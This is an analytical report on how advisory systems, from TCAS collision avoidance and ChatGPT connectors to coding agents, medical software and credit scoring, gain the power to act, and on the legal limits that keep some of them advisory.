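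For most of its history, the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) has only advised pilots, though it follows fixed rules and is not AI in the usual sense. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, independently of ground controllers. It first issues a traffic advisory, a warning that another aircraft may become a threat. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory such as "Climb" or "Descend", and the pilot flies the manoeuvre. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their advice so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

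This only works if both crews comply. On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board, according to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German investigation. TCAS had told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) recounts from the cockpit recording that a Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev to descend at almost the same moment. Its crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The BFU timeline shows that eight seconds before impact, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb faster, although they were not climbing.

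FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators criticised the Swiss air traffic service most heavily, but also found the international rules on responding to TCAS ambiguous. Regulators then decided that TCAS instructions would take precedence over a controller's. TCAS still could not move the aircraft, but its advice had gained authority, as the glucose monitor's had, and crews had much less freedom to reject it.

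Pilots still fell short of what the rule required. In the safety magazine HindSight (2008), Paule Botargues, the engineer who led Airbus's work on the problem, described pilots reacting late, too strongly or even in the wrong direction, and she blamed surprise and stress. To follow an advisory, a pilot had to switch off the autopilot and the flight director (the guidance bars on the main display), then adjust the aircraft's pitch until its vertical speed entered a green zone on an instrument. Pilots rarely flew this way at other times.

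Airbus therefore linked TCAS to the autopilot. Botargues traces the project to needs expressed by airline pilots and recommendations from airworthiness authorities, while Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) presents it as a response to Überlingen. Both accounts may well be true. European regulators certified the function for the A380 in 2009. If the autopilot is on when an advisory comes, it flies the manoeuvre unless the pilot overrides it. If the autopilot is off, the guidance bars show the pilot how to fly the manoeuvre.

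Coupling the autopilot to TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, replaced the pilot's approval of a manoeuvre with a right to interrupt it. SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, a requirements document from a European air traffic research programme, explains that crews could ignore an advisory under the old procedure by doing nothing, but must act deliberately to ignore one when the autopilot is coupled. The document also says that crews should not be able to switch off the automatic response in advance while TCAS is still issuing resolution advisories, because the other aircraft may be manoeuvring on the assumption that the crew will comply. A crew that doesn't intend to follow such advisories should set TCAS to give traffic warnings only.

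IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, accepted automatic avoidance in its position paper *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* (2014), on condition that crews are warned before any automatic change of path and can disengage the autopilot before or during the manoeuvre. Airbus designed its automatic avoidance function to be easy to supervise. For most manoeuvres, it aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the green zone, because trials had shown that a needle resting on the zone's boundary could mislead the crew.

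SESAR's simulations suggest that the coupling makes collisions less likely if the autopilot reacts quickly or firmly enough. The collision rate fell in every scenario when the aircraft began its manoeuvre within three seconds at 0.15 g, within four seconds at 0.20 g, or within five seconds at 0.30 g. Starting from level flight, all three bring the aircraft to a climb of 1,500 feet per minute about eight seconds after the advisory. The simulations assumed that crews would reject advisories as often as before, so the benefit did not depend on better compliance.

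*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 collision-avoidance advisories from a year of European radar data. Pilots followed between 38% and 55% of them correctly, depending on how and when compliance was measured. For instructions to climb or descend, the figure never exceeded 33%. Many of the failures were weak responses in the right direction, and radar tracks aircraft movements imperfectly. The study found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, but it did not separate out the aircraft that had the automatic function, so it cannot show whether the function helps.

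Direct evidence on the function is thinner. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of advisories across more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s. This shows that pilots accept the function, but not that it prevents collisions. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that automatic responses increased the share of runs with full compliance in their experiment. However, the aircraft spent much less of the advisory in compliance when the manoeuvre was a climb through the other aircraft's altitude, so the average improvement appears to hide a serious weakness in that kind of encounter.

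### Common features and the selection problem

The chillers, insulin pumps and autopilots were already automated and could take electronic commands before anyone connected them to an advisory system, and the person in between was partly relaying numbers from one machine to another. Each system also has a measurable target, feedback within seconds or minutes, and an older mode to fall back on. People kept a role in all three, mostly setting limits and watching for problems. An advisory system would be much harder to convert to automatic control if its mistakes took years to appear or nobody could measure its goal.

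The cases suggest that the burden on people usually starts the shift from advice to control, and that evidence of safety affects how fast it happens. Operators disliked the manual work, patients needed to sleep, and pilots struggled with an unfamiliar manoeuvre under stress. Where a regulator had to approve the product, the manufacturer had to produce evidence first, roughly as Karnofsky expected. Lewis and Leibrand faced no such requirement and moved sooner, which fits Gwern's argument better. As far as its announcements show, Google didn't need outside approval either, but it had two years of experience with the adviser when it announced the change.

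We can't estimate from these three cases how often advisory systems gain write access, because we included only systems that did. We would have the same three histories whether three in five advisory systems had converted or three in five thousand, and others, including much medical software, have stayed advisory. A fair estimate would have to start with a list of advisory deployments made before their outcomes were known, then follow each one.

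Airbus's AP/FD TCAS function lets the autopilot fly the collision-avoidance maneuvers that TCAS otherwise only advises pilots to make. According to SKYbrary's *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, only 33% of Airbus A330s and 31% of the A320 family had it enabled in September 2021, some twelve years after it was first certified. Some of the others lacked the necessary equipment, but Airbus says a number had everything installed and needed only activation. The function is now standard on new aircraft, so its share of the fleet can keep rising even if airlines convert no old ones.

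## Chatbots, coding assistants and connectors that gained write access

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only produce text. Four years later it can send email, edit files stored with other companies, fill in forms on websites and run agents that keep working while the user is away. Products like this can act without physical equipment such as a pump or autopilot, and usually without a regulator's approval, so they have moved from advice to action much faster than physical systems did. Their makers publish dated release notes, so the changes are fairly easy to trace.

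Release notes describe what a vendor offers but rarely include how many customers use it. A census of the tools people download for AI agents and data from two companies that count agents' requests provide better evidence of use. One measure puts the share of tool use that involves acting at 65% and another puts it at 7%, mostly because the sources count different things.

### ChatGPT, from plugins to personal agents

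ChatGPT gained its first means of acting within four months of its launch. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) date the first plugins to 23 March 2023, when people on a waiting list could start connecting the chatbot to the web, to a tool for running code and to other companies' services. That May, OpenAI offered plugins to everyone on its paid Plus plan. A plugin could do whatever the company behind it allowed, which could include write access. Subscribers had to opt in several times to get it, by turning plugins on in a panel of beta features, selecting them from a menu and then installing each one from a store.

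OpenAI phased out the plugins in 2024, and its next attempt to link ChatGPT to other services began with read access. In May and June 2025 it introduced connectors, which let ChatGPT search a user's accounts at services such as GitHub, Dropbox, Gmail and Outlook. At first they worked only in deep research, a mode that produces long reports with citations. By August, paying users could connect Gmail and Google Calendar to ordinary chats, and ChatGPT would use them whenever they seemed relevant.

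For email, this made ChatGPT only an adviser. It could find a message and suggest a reply, but the connector could not send one. This restriction lasted less than a year. According to the news item *ChatGPT Gets Write Access to Google and Microsoft Productivity Apps*, OpenAI announced on 18 March 2026 that ChatGPT could send email through Outlook, edit Google documents and schedule meetings, whereas before it could only read and summarise. OpenAI's own notes for the same month also list new write functions for the file and project services Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox. In April OpenAI let ChatGPT send mail from a shared Outlook mailbox, and in June it let users with Gmail or Outlook connected draft and send email without leaving the chat.

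This conversion of an email assistant is well documented. The same product read people's mail in 2025 and sent it in 2026. Some apps gained new functions only if the user chose to reconnect them. This applied to people who already used Box, Notion, Linear or Dropbox, so some old connections may have stayed read-only for a long time.

ChatGPT had gained write access through websites earlier, in July 2025, when it got an agent mode that operates a web browser. For about eight months, a user could have ChatGPT press "send" on a webmail page even though its Gmail connector could not send anything. Stein illustrates the general point with Google Drive, which ChatGPT can reach through a dedicated tool, a browser with the user's login, or code that holds the right credentials. We therefore learn little about what a system with a browser can do from knowing that one of its connectors is read-only.

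In July 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that uses connected apps and files and can run on a schedule. The following month it could also use websites that require a login, for example to book an appointment or sign up for a utility plan. The user enters the password, and ChatGPT asks for confirmation before it completes a reservation or payment. OpenAI also let paying users set up tasks that start automatically when an email arrives.

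Dots, which followed on 29 September 2026, are always-on agents. Each has its own cloud computer. Its owner gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do on its own. At first, dots were available only on the more expensive plans. In late October, OpenAI began letting US Pro subscribers text their dot, which can also text them first when it has an update.

| When | What ChatGPT gained | Was acting the default? |
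|---|---|---|
| March to May 2023 | Plugins | No. Users joined a waiting list or a beta, then installed each plugin |
| May to August 2025 | Connectors that read files, email and calendars | These could not act. Users connected each account |
| July 2025 | Agent mode, which operates a browser | No. Users selected it for a task |
| September 2025 | Instant Checkout, for buying products in a chat | No. Buyers confirmed each purchase |
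| March to June 2026 | Connected apps that can write, including email | No. Users connected the app, and some had to reconnect it |
| July 2026 | ChatGPT Work | Users chose it for a task. For large organisations it was off for two weeks, then came on unless an administrator had opted out |
| September 2026 | Dots | No. Users created their own, and Enterprise workspaces started with them off |

### What happened to the defaults

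The ability to act was opt-in at nearly every launch. The main exception is ChatGPT Work in large organisations, where an agent was switched on if the administrator did nothing for two weeks. But once an app has write access, the defaults are more permissive about how often ChatGPT must ask before using it.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings:

- "Always ask" requires approval even for reading.
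- "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read freely, but it must ask before making any change.
- "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it make changes that count as low-risk.
- "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts. The standard account-wide menu leaves this one out, though users can sometimes choose it for a single app.

By September 2026, ChatGPT allowed low-risk actions by default on personal accounts. Businesses had received a similar default in June. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) state that ChatGPT reads from connected apps automatically and asks before taking actions that could have a meaningful effect elsewhere, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Under either default, ChatGPT can make minor changes without asking for approval, and OpenAI's system determines which changes are minor.

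A user can also loosen the setting while approving a single action. When ChatGPT asks for approval, it may offer one button that allows the action once and another that also allows all later low-risk actions on the same account. Some personal accounts also get an "Always allow" button. Members of company workspaces do not, which seems sensible because they would be giving up the organisation's control as well as their own.

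In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that ChatGPT asked for confirmation every time it updated a Notion page, although the user always approved. The user suggested allowing bulk updates for 30 minutes at a time, or asking only before destructive actions. We can't tell from one post how common the complaint is, but it is a good example of how autonomy creep can start, because ChatGPT already had write access and the user's approval was the only thing slowing it down.

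OpenAI gave a comparable reason for a change to Health, the part of ChatGPT that reads medical records and fitness data. More than 70% of Health users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use that data without asking each time, so OpenAI made new connections follow the user's general setting. That figure covers only reading data, but by default the general setting also allows low-risk actions without asking. ChatGPT still asks before a sensitive step, such as emailing a training plan to a running partner.

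OpenAI's stated reasons for adding the new powers fit Gwern's account of why advisers gain authority somewhat better than Karnofsky's. They are mostly about saving effort and what users already do, rather than evidence that the powers are safe. This is only weak support for Gwern's account, because a company would not normally put its safety tests in release notes. The confirmation step for payments also suggests that OpenAI treats some actions as riskier than others.

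ChatGPT's Finances feature, which lets users link their bank accounts, is one exception to the general movement towards action. When it launched in May 2026, OpenAI said it could not move money, pay bills, place trades or file taxes. By October OpenAI had extended it from Pro subscribers to free users in the United States and added credit scores, but had not announced any power to move money. The limit does not apply to all of ChatGPT, since ChatGPT Work can complete a payment on a website once the user confirms it.

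OpenAI withdrew another read-only product after five months. In May 2026 it launched a version of its Microsoft Teams app that made a company's messages available for reference but could not write. In October it retired this version and its other administrator-managed syncing connectors, and directed customers to apps that work with live accounts. At least one of these, the Google Drive app, can edit documents. The old connector was read-only by design, so customers who move to this app have to rely on an administrator's settings to prevent edits.

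OpenAI's *Admin controls security and compliance for plugins and apps* notes that for some apps, administrators can grant or refuse access but cannot choose which actions to allow or decide how ChatGPT handles newly added ones. An organisation could approve such an app when it can only read data and later find that it has gained write access.

### Coding assistants

GitHub Copilot began in June 2021 as a preview that suggested the next line or function as a programmer typed. The programmer pressed Tab to accept. Strictly speaking, this was already level 5 on the ten-level scale, because the editor inserted the text once the programmer agreed, but a suggestion changed only the open file. In February 2025 GitHub previewed an agent mode that could edit several files and run commands. That May it added a coding agent that takes a written task, works on it in the cloud and opens a pull request,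 a proposal to merge changes into shared code. Users had to assign it a task, and in large organisations an administrator had to enable it first.

A coding agent that opens a pull request is partly advising and partly acting. It needs write access to the project because it creates a separate branch of the code and changes files there. But it only proposes changes to the main version, and somebody else decides whether to merge them. An organisation could remove that decision by letting the agent merge its own proposals, while using much the same product.

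OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, was an agent from its launch in 2025, so it didn't start as an adviser, but it shows how authority can grow after write access is first granted. In August 2025 programmers could use Codex in their editor, hand it tasks to finish in the cloud, and have it review pull requests automatically. An app released in February 2026 let one person run several Codex agents at once, each in its own copy of the code, then edit the changes, discard them or turn them into a pull request. In May OpenAI made a "goal mode" generally available, in which Codex keeps working towards an outcome the user describes. It also let eligible users keep Codex operating their Mac after the screen had locked.

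Codex could already edit files before these steps, which increased how long it could work and how much of the computer it could reach before a person looked at the result. OpenAI was more careful with its largest customers. For instance, when Codex became able to click and type in Windows applications, OpenAI switched the function off by default for Enterprise accounts.

Coding agents also make it easier to give other agents the means to act. Stein found that the share of newly created MCP servers with traces of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The true share of AI-assisted servers is probably higher, since the method only detects clearly labelled traces. If an organisation wants its assistant to update the customer database and no suitable tool exists, a coding agent can now often write one.

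### Counting the tools

Stein's census, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the largest attempt so far to measure how much of the market has moved from reading to acting. It began with 73,338 possible MCP servers found on GitHub and Smithery, an online registry. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked whether each was a real server rather than, say, a page of documentation. After removing duplicates and servers that did not clearly define their tools, Stein had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

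The same model then sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action. Besides the 81% agreement with human labels, Stein reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7, which is fairly good. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Stein also separated narrow tools, which work with one service, from general-purpose ones such as browser control. Human agreement on that distinction was much weaker, with a kappa of 0.3.

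About 51% of published tools are for perception, 13% for reasoning and 36% for action, but 11,174 of the servers, or 58%, contain at least one action tool. The share of servers is more relevant to advisory deployments, because a deployment stops being advisory if the organisation enables even one action tool.

To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download counts from NPM and PyPI, two registries from which programmers install software packages. By these counts, the share of action tools rose from 27% to 65% over 16 months. Among servers published by registered companies, such as PayPal or Microsoft, it rose from 21% to 71%. These companies' servers account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads, so hobbyists alone do not explain the increase.

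Tools for controlling browsers and whole computers drove most of the rise. At first the growth came from tools for particular programs and services, with a little from tools for running code. Later it came increasingly from servers like Microsoft's Playwright, which lets an agent operate a web browser. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that can act. If the classification is roughly right, much of the new write access lets agents do anything a person can do on a website, which is far harder to limit than permission to use one service.

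The stakes are mostly moderate. Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, and a typical action tool edits files. Payments are a small exception, but Stein found that the number of servers able to execute them grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many of these servers handle cryptocurrencies, where a mistaken transfer can be impossible to reverse.

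### What the downloads leave out

Download counts measure installations, not tool calls. Somebody may install a server and never use it, and an automated process may reinstall the same server each time it starts a new virtual machine. Stein warns that the data might mostly show which tools developers are trying out rather than which ones organisations use every day. The counts also omit remote servers and connectors built into chatbots, so they would miss most of ChatGPT's own move from read-only to write access.

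The way Stein converts downloads into tool use matters even more. The registries count installations of a whole server, so Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on it. Suppose 100 people install a search server with one tool, and another 100 install a browser server with 20 tools, 16 of which take actions. This method gives 2,100 uses, of which 1,600 (76%) are actions. Yet half of the installations were for search, and some people with the browser server may only use it to read web pages. A shift towards large servers with many action tools would therefore raise the action share even if people's behaviour hardly changed.

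The starting figure is also uncertain. The action share at the beginning of the period is 27% in the paper but 24% in Stein's post on the institute's blog. Several other figures differ slightly too, which suggests that the two texts used different versions of the data. A few popular servers could easily have shifted the early percentages, because MCP only appeared in November 2024 and all the matched servers together had about 80,000 downloads a month in January 2025, compared with 14 million a year later. The action share rose by 38 points using the paper's figure and 41 using the blog's, so the difference does not affect the main result.

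Stein recorded each server's tools only once, so the census also misses servers that gained action tools after people had installed them. This omission biases the census in the opposite direction from most of the limits above.

*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), by the language model developer Cohere, covers a larger set of tools and applies a much stricter test. In May 2026, Cohere collected 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers from seven public directories. It then matched each tool to the closest task in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and used a language model to judge whether the tool carries out that whole task. Only 2.6% of the tools did.

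Stein's 36% and Cohere's 2.6% are compatible because taking an action is much easier than finishing a job. Stein counts a tool that changes one field in a customer record as an action tool, but Cohere counts it as just one step of a process that somebody else has to coordinate. Cohere also judges tools one at a time, while an agent can chain many of them. Its low figure is therefore weak evidence that agents can change little. Cohere treats the figure as a minimum because companies do not publish the tools they build for their own internal systems.

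Cohere compared the tools published for 65 occupations with a survey that asked workers which tasks they would like to automate and experts which tasks AI could do. Developers had built tools for the work that experts judged feasible, and workers' wishes did not predict which tools they built. This complicates the idea that advisory systems gain power because their users are tired of carrying out the advice. That may be true in a particular deployment, as it was for Google's operators, but developers seem to make most action tools because the tasks are feasible to automate.

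### Counting what agents do

Two companies that connect AI agents to business software publish figures on actual requests. One of them, Composio, connects agents to hundreds of apps. Its *Agents @ Work* (2026) reports that in the week before 18 November 2026, 93% of the requests in its sample were reads, while 2.6% created records, 2.6% updated them and 2.0% deleted them.

Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira and the document system Confluence, has a very different figure. Its MCP server handles more than five million tool calls on a working day, and nearly a third are writes, such as opening a work item or changing its status, which would be roughly one and a half million writes a day. Atlassian sells these products and is openly enthusiastic about agents that contribute to them, but it has access to the logs, and there is no obvious reason to doubt the count.

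Part of the difference comes from the kind of work. Composio's figures vary enormously between jobs:

| Job | Reads for each write | Writes as a share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 1.8 | 36% |
| Documents and files | 5 | 17% |
| Code and issues | 6 | 14% |
| Tasks | 22 | 4% |
| Email | 44 | 2% |
| Calendars | 108 | 1% |

Communication apps make up more than 40% of Composio's traffic, and an agent using them may search through dozens of messages before it sends one. Developer tools make up less than 5% of that traffic, while software and IT work accounts for 90% of Stein's downloads, so the two sources describe mostly different agents.

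The mix of jobs cannot be the whole explanation, however. Tasks and code issues are the categories closest to what people do in Jira, and even there writes make up a far smaller share on Composio than on Atlassian's server. A likely reason is that the companies count different units. Composio counts each request to an app, so an agent that pages through a long list generates many reads. Atlassian counts calls to its tools, and says a single lookup can return a work item together with related documents and conversations. If an agent makes ten requests to gather background and then one to update a ticket, 9% of its requests are writes. If a better-designed tool gathers the same material in two calls, the share rises to 33%, although the agent has changed the same thing. Neither company publishes enough detail to confirm this explanation.

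| Source | What the share is of | Share that acts or writes |
|---|---|---|
| Stein | Published tools | 36% |
| Stein | Published servers, counting any with an action tool | 58% |
| Stein | Tools on downloaded servers, February 2026 | 65% |
| Cohere | Published tools that complete a whole work task | 2.6% |
| Atlassian | Calls to its own server | Nearly a third |
| Composio | Requests to apps in one week | 7% |

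These figures can all be right. An email agent might have ten tools, six of which can send, move or delete messages. Stein's method would count 60% of its tools as action tools. If the agent behaves like the average one on Composio, it reads 44 times for each write, so only about 2% of its requests change anything. It still has write access, and one bad deletion may matter more than all the reading.

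The split between reads and writes on Composio therefore doesn't show whether most agents are still advisers. An agent that acts usually has to read first, often a lot, so a high share of reads doesn't mean that most agents only advise. Nor does the 7% share of writes mean that most agents act. Suppose 100 agents make 100 requests each, and 700 of the 10,000 requests are writes. If every agent makes 7 writes, none of them is advisory. If 10 agents make 70 writes each and the other 90 only read, up to 90 may be advisory.

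Customers' use of write access can lead a vendor to offer more of it. After seeing that writes made up nearly a third of calls, Atlassian added functions that let an agent create a work item, attach a file, find someone to assign the item to and link it to the incident that caused it, in one sequence. Customers who had connected an agent to look things up could now have it do considerably more, if their permissions allowed it.

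## Deployments that law and liability hold to advice

OpenAI did not need a regulator's permission to let ChatGPT send email, but a company whose software would prescribe a drug or refuse a loan often faces laws that assume a person decides. Medicine and credit therefore provide some of the best evidence against the view that advisory systems inevitably gain the power to act. However, the legal limits vary in strength, and several protect a person's formal role better than they protect that person's judgement.

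### The American exemption for clinical advice

In the United States, software meant to help diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, so the FDA regulates it and may have to review it before sale. In December 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The FDA published its reading of the exemption in September 2022 and loosened it in January 2026. Under the current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), exempt software must meet all four of these criteria:

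1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sources such as heart monitors and gene sequencers.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

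The FDA gives examples of two very similar products, one that passes and one that does not. The one that passes ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer, using the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. It gives the oncologist the full study reports, a summary of how strong each study is, the studies that best match the patient and the warnings from each drug's label.

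The other ranks treatments for depression by the same method. Its users have enough time and training to assess the evidence, and they can see which parts of the patient's record it used. But it does not provide the full reports, identify the closest studies or show the warnings, so it fails the fourth criterion and the FDA would regulate it as a device.

Neither product can prescribe, so both are advisory deployments. They differ only in how well a clinician could check the advice. Checking is a practical response to Yudkowsky's objection that a tool has to choose what to explain to its user, because the clinician can read the studies behind the software's summary. It works only where such studies exist and someone has time to read them.

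The FDA does not accept that a clinician can independently review advice in an emergency, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Software that estimates a patient's general risk of future heart trouble can therefore avoid regulation as a device, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also counts as a device, even though it only prompts someone to check the patient.

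The main change in 2026 concerned software that recommends a single option. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option, such as a particular antibiotic, is clinically appropriate. The agency still reads the law as requiring a list, partly because Congress wrote "recommendations" in the plural. Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how a developer should determine that only one option is appropriate.

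On the ten-level scale of automation, this extends light regulation from levels 2 and 3 to level 4, the last advisory level. The change is sensible in some cases, since adding poor options to a list helps nobody. But a doctor who sees one antibiotic instead of five has less room for judgement, even though the software has gained no write access.

The exemption seems fairly firm, because it is in a statute and neither version of the guidance lets exempt software carry out its own advice. The FDA's interpretation is much less firm, because the guidance is not binding and the agency changed its approach to single recommendations in just over three years without a new law.

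### Radiology

Software that analyses a scan cannot use this exemption even if it only advises. Radiology tools must therefore meet the FDA's requirements for devices either way, so their makers gain less by keeping them advisory. Most have stayed advisory anyway. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices includes roughly a thousand for radiology. Most mark suspicious areas, take measurements or move urgent scans up the queue, and a radiologist still reads the images.

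The largest trial of such assistance, MASAI, took place in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Examinations with the highest score went to two radiologists and the rest to one. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) compared this with the usual double reading in about 106,000 women. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

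A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the software advised on whether a woman had cancer. But its score also determined how many people read her images. For most women, the software in effect replaced the second reader, and we would miss this if we asked only whether a human signed the report.

A few products go further and operate autonomously. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report chest X-rays on which it finds nothing abnormal, leaving the rest to radiologists. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested it on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, or 99%, whereas the hospitals' original reports had identified 72%. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones. Even if a hospital accepted every report ChestLink produced,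 people would still have to report more than nine in ten of these X-rays.

Outside radiology, the FDA has allowed software to screen alone since 2018, when it authorised IDx-DR to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. A primary-care clinic can use the software's result to determine whether to refer a patient, without a specialist interpreting the image. In the trial that supported the authorisation, the software correctly identified about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it. Its maker accepted liability for the diagnoses. A company that sells an assistive tool can usually leave much of that liability with the clinician who makes the final decision, which gives the company a reason to keep the tool assistive.

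Radiology is good evidence that a market can remain mostly advisory for years after software can do parts of the job alone. It is harder to say how much of this is due to law, because radiologists do more than sort normal images from abnormal ones, and on the Danish figures a fully automatic tool would have saved only a modest amount of work. If the tools could safely clear most normal images, hospitals would have much more reason to ask for products that report alone, and regulators have already shown that they will approve some.

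### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is publicly allowing AI to move from advice to action, with stated dates and conditions. Since 2024, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. On 6 January 2026, the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use an AI system to renew prescriptions.

The patient confirms their identity online and answers a chatbot's questions, and the system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The company initially charged $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics (2026).

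The human check shrinks in three phases, which the state set out in Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026):

| Phase | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| One | Reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Reviews each renewal soon after the AI has issued it |
| Three | Reviews a random sample |

Doctronic has to demonstrate consistent safety before it moves to the next phase. In all three phases, the AI is not allowed to renew prescriptions for controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one. The state can cancel the pilot.

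Even phase one is closer to an approval prompt than to pure advice, because the system prepares the whole renewal and the physician only has to agree. In phase two, the system renews prescriptions without prior human approval, so by the time a physician corrects a mistake, the patient may already have the pills.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. It also reported no robust evidence of benefits yet, because most measures of benefit were due in later phases. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

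Later figures cover the first five months. TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations at first and 97% after a second review, though the sample was small. If those rates held for 100 requests, the AI would renew 72 prescriptions, and physicians would question six or seven of them at first and still object to about two after a second review. In phase three, most of those prescriptions would be issued before anyone reviewed them.

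The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone cannot show that the system is safe to act independently. That seems right, partly because a physician who already has the AI's recommendation may be inclined to agree with it. A small sample could also easily miss rare and serious errors.

Utah's doctors had little power to stop the pilot. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting that the board had learned of the agreement only after the fact and asking the state to suspend it. The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a reasonable defence of phase one, but the board was mainly concerned about what would follow. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that physicians were still checking every refill and that the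 company expected to move to full automation soon.

By autumn the state had gone further with a different company. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's app may start adults on acne creams and other topical treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample every week. In April the state had cited the ban on new prescriptions as a safeguard in the Doctronic pilot. Doctronic's terms did not change, but the ban applied only to its agreement and was not state policy. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, counts three new pilots that could end in care without human review.

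Utah can waive only its own rules, so federal law still applies. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The app would struggle to qualify for the exemption for clinical advice, because it analyses photographs of the face and serves patients directly. But federal law constrains a company only if somebody enforces it, and the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to act against Utah's refill programme.

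The pilots show that a government can loosen a legal limit on AI within months when it wants to test the alternative. They also show a better way to do this than the gradual changes common in office software, because each step has a condition attached and critics can learn of it and argue against it beforehand.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This is in principle a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. It allows exceptions, with safeguards, for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

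Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that the word "solely" in Article 22 has long worried lawyers, because an organisation could add a person at the last step and say that the decision was no longer automated. The EU's data-protection authorities tried to close this loophole in 2018 guidelines, which require the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and their involvement to be more than a token gesture.

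The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

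SCHUFA's scoring system was advisory by the definition used here, because it could not refuse anyone a loan. The court still held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the recipient "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases.

The court was also concerned that treating only the bank's refusal as a decision, and the score as mere preparation, would let both companies avoid explaining the score. The applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She could demand one from the bank, but the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

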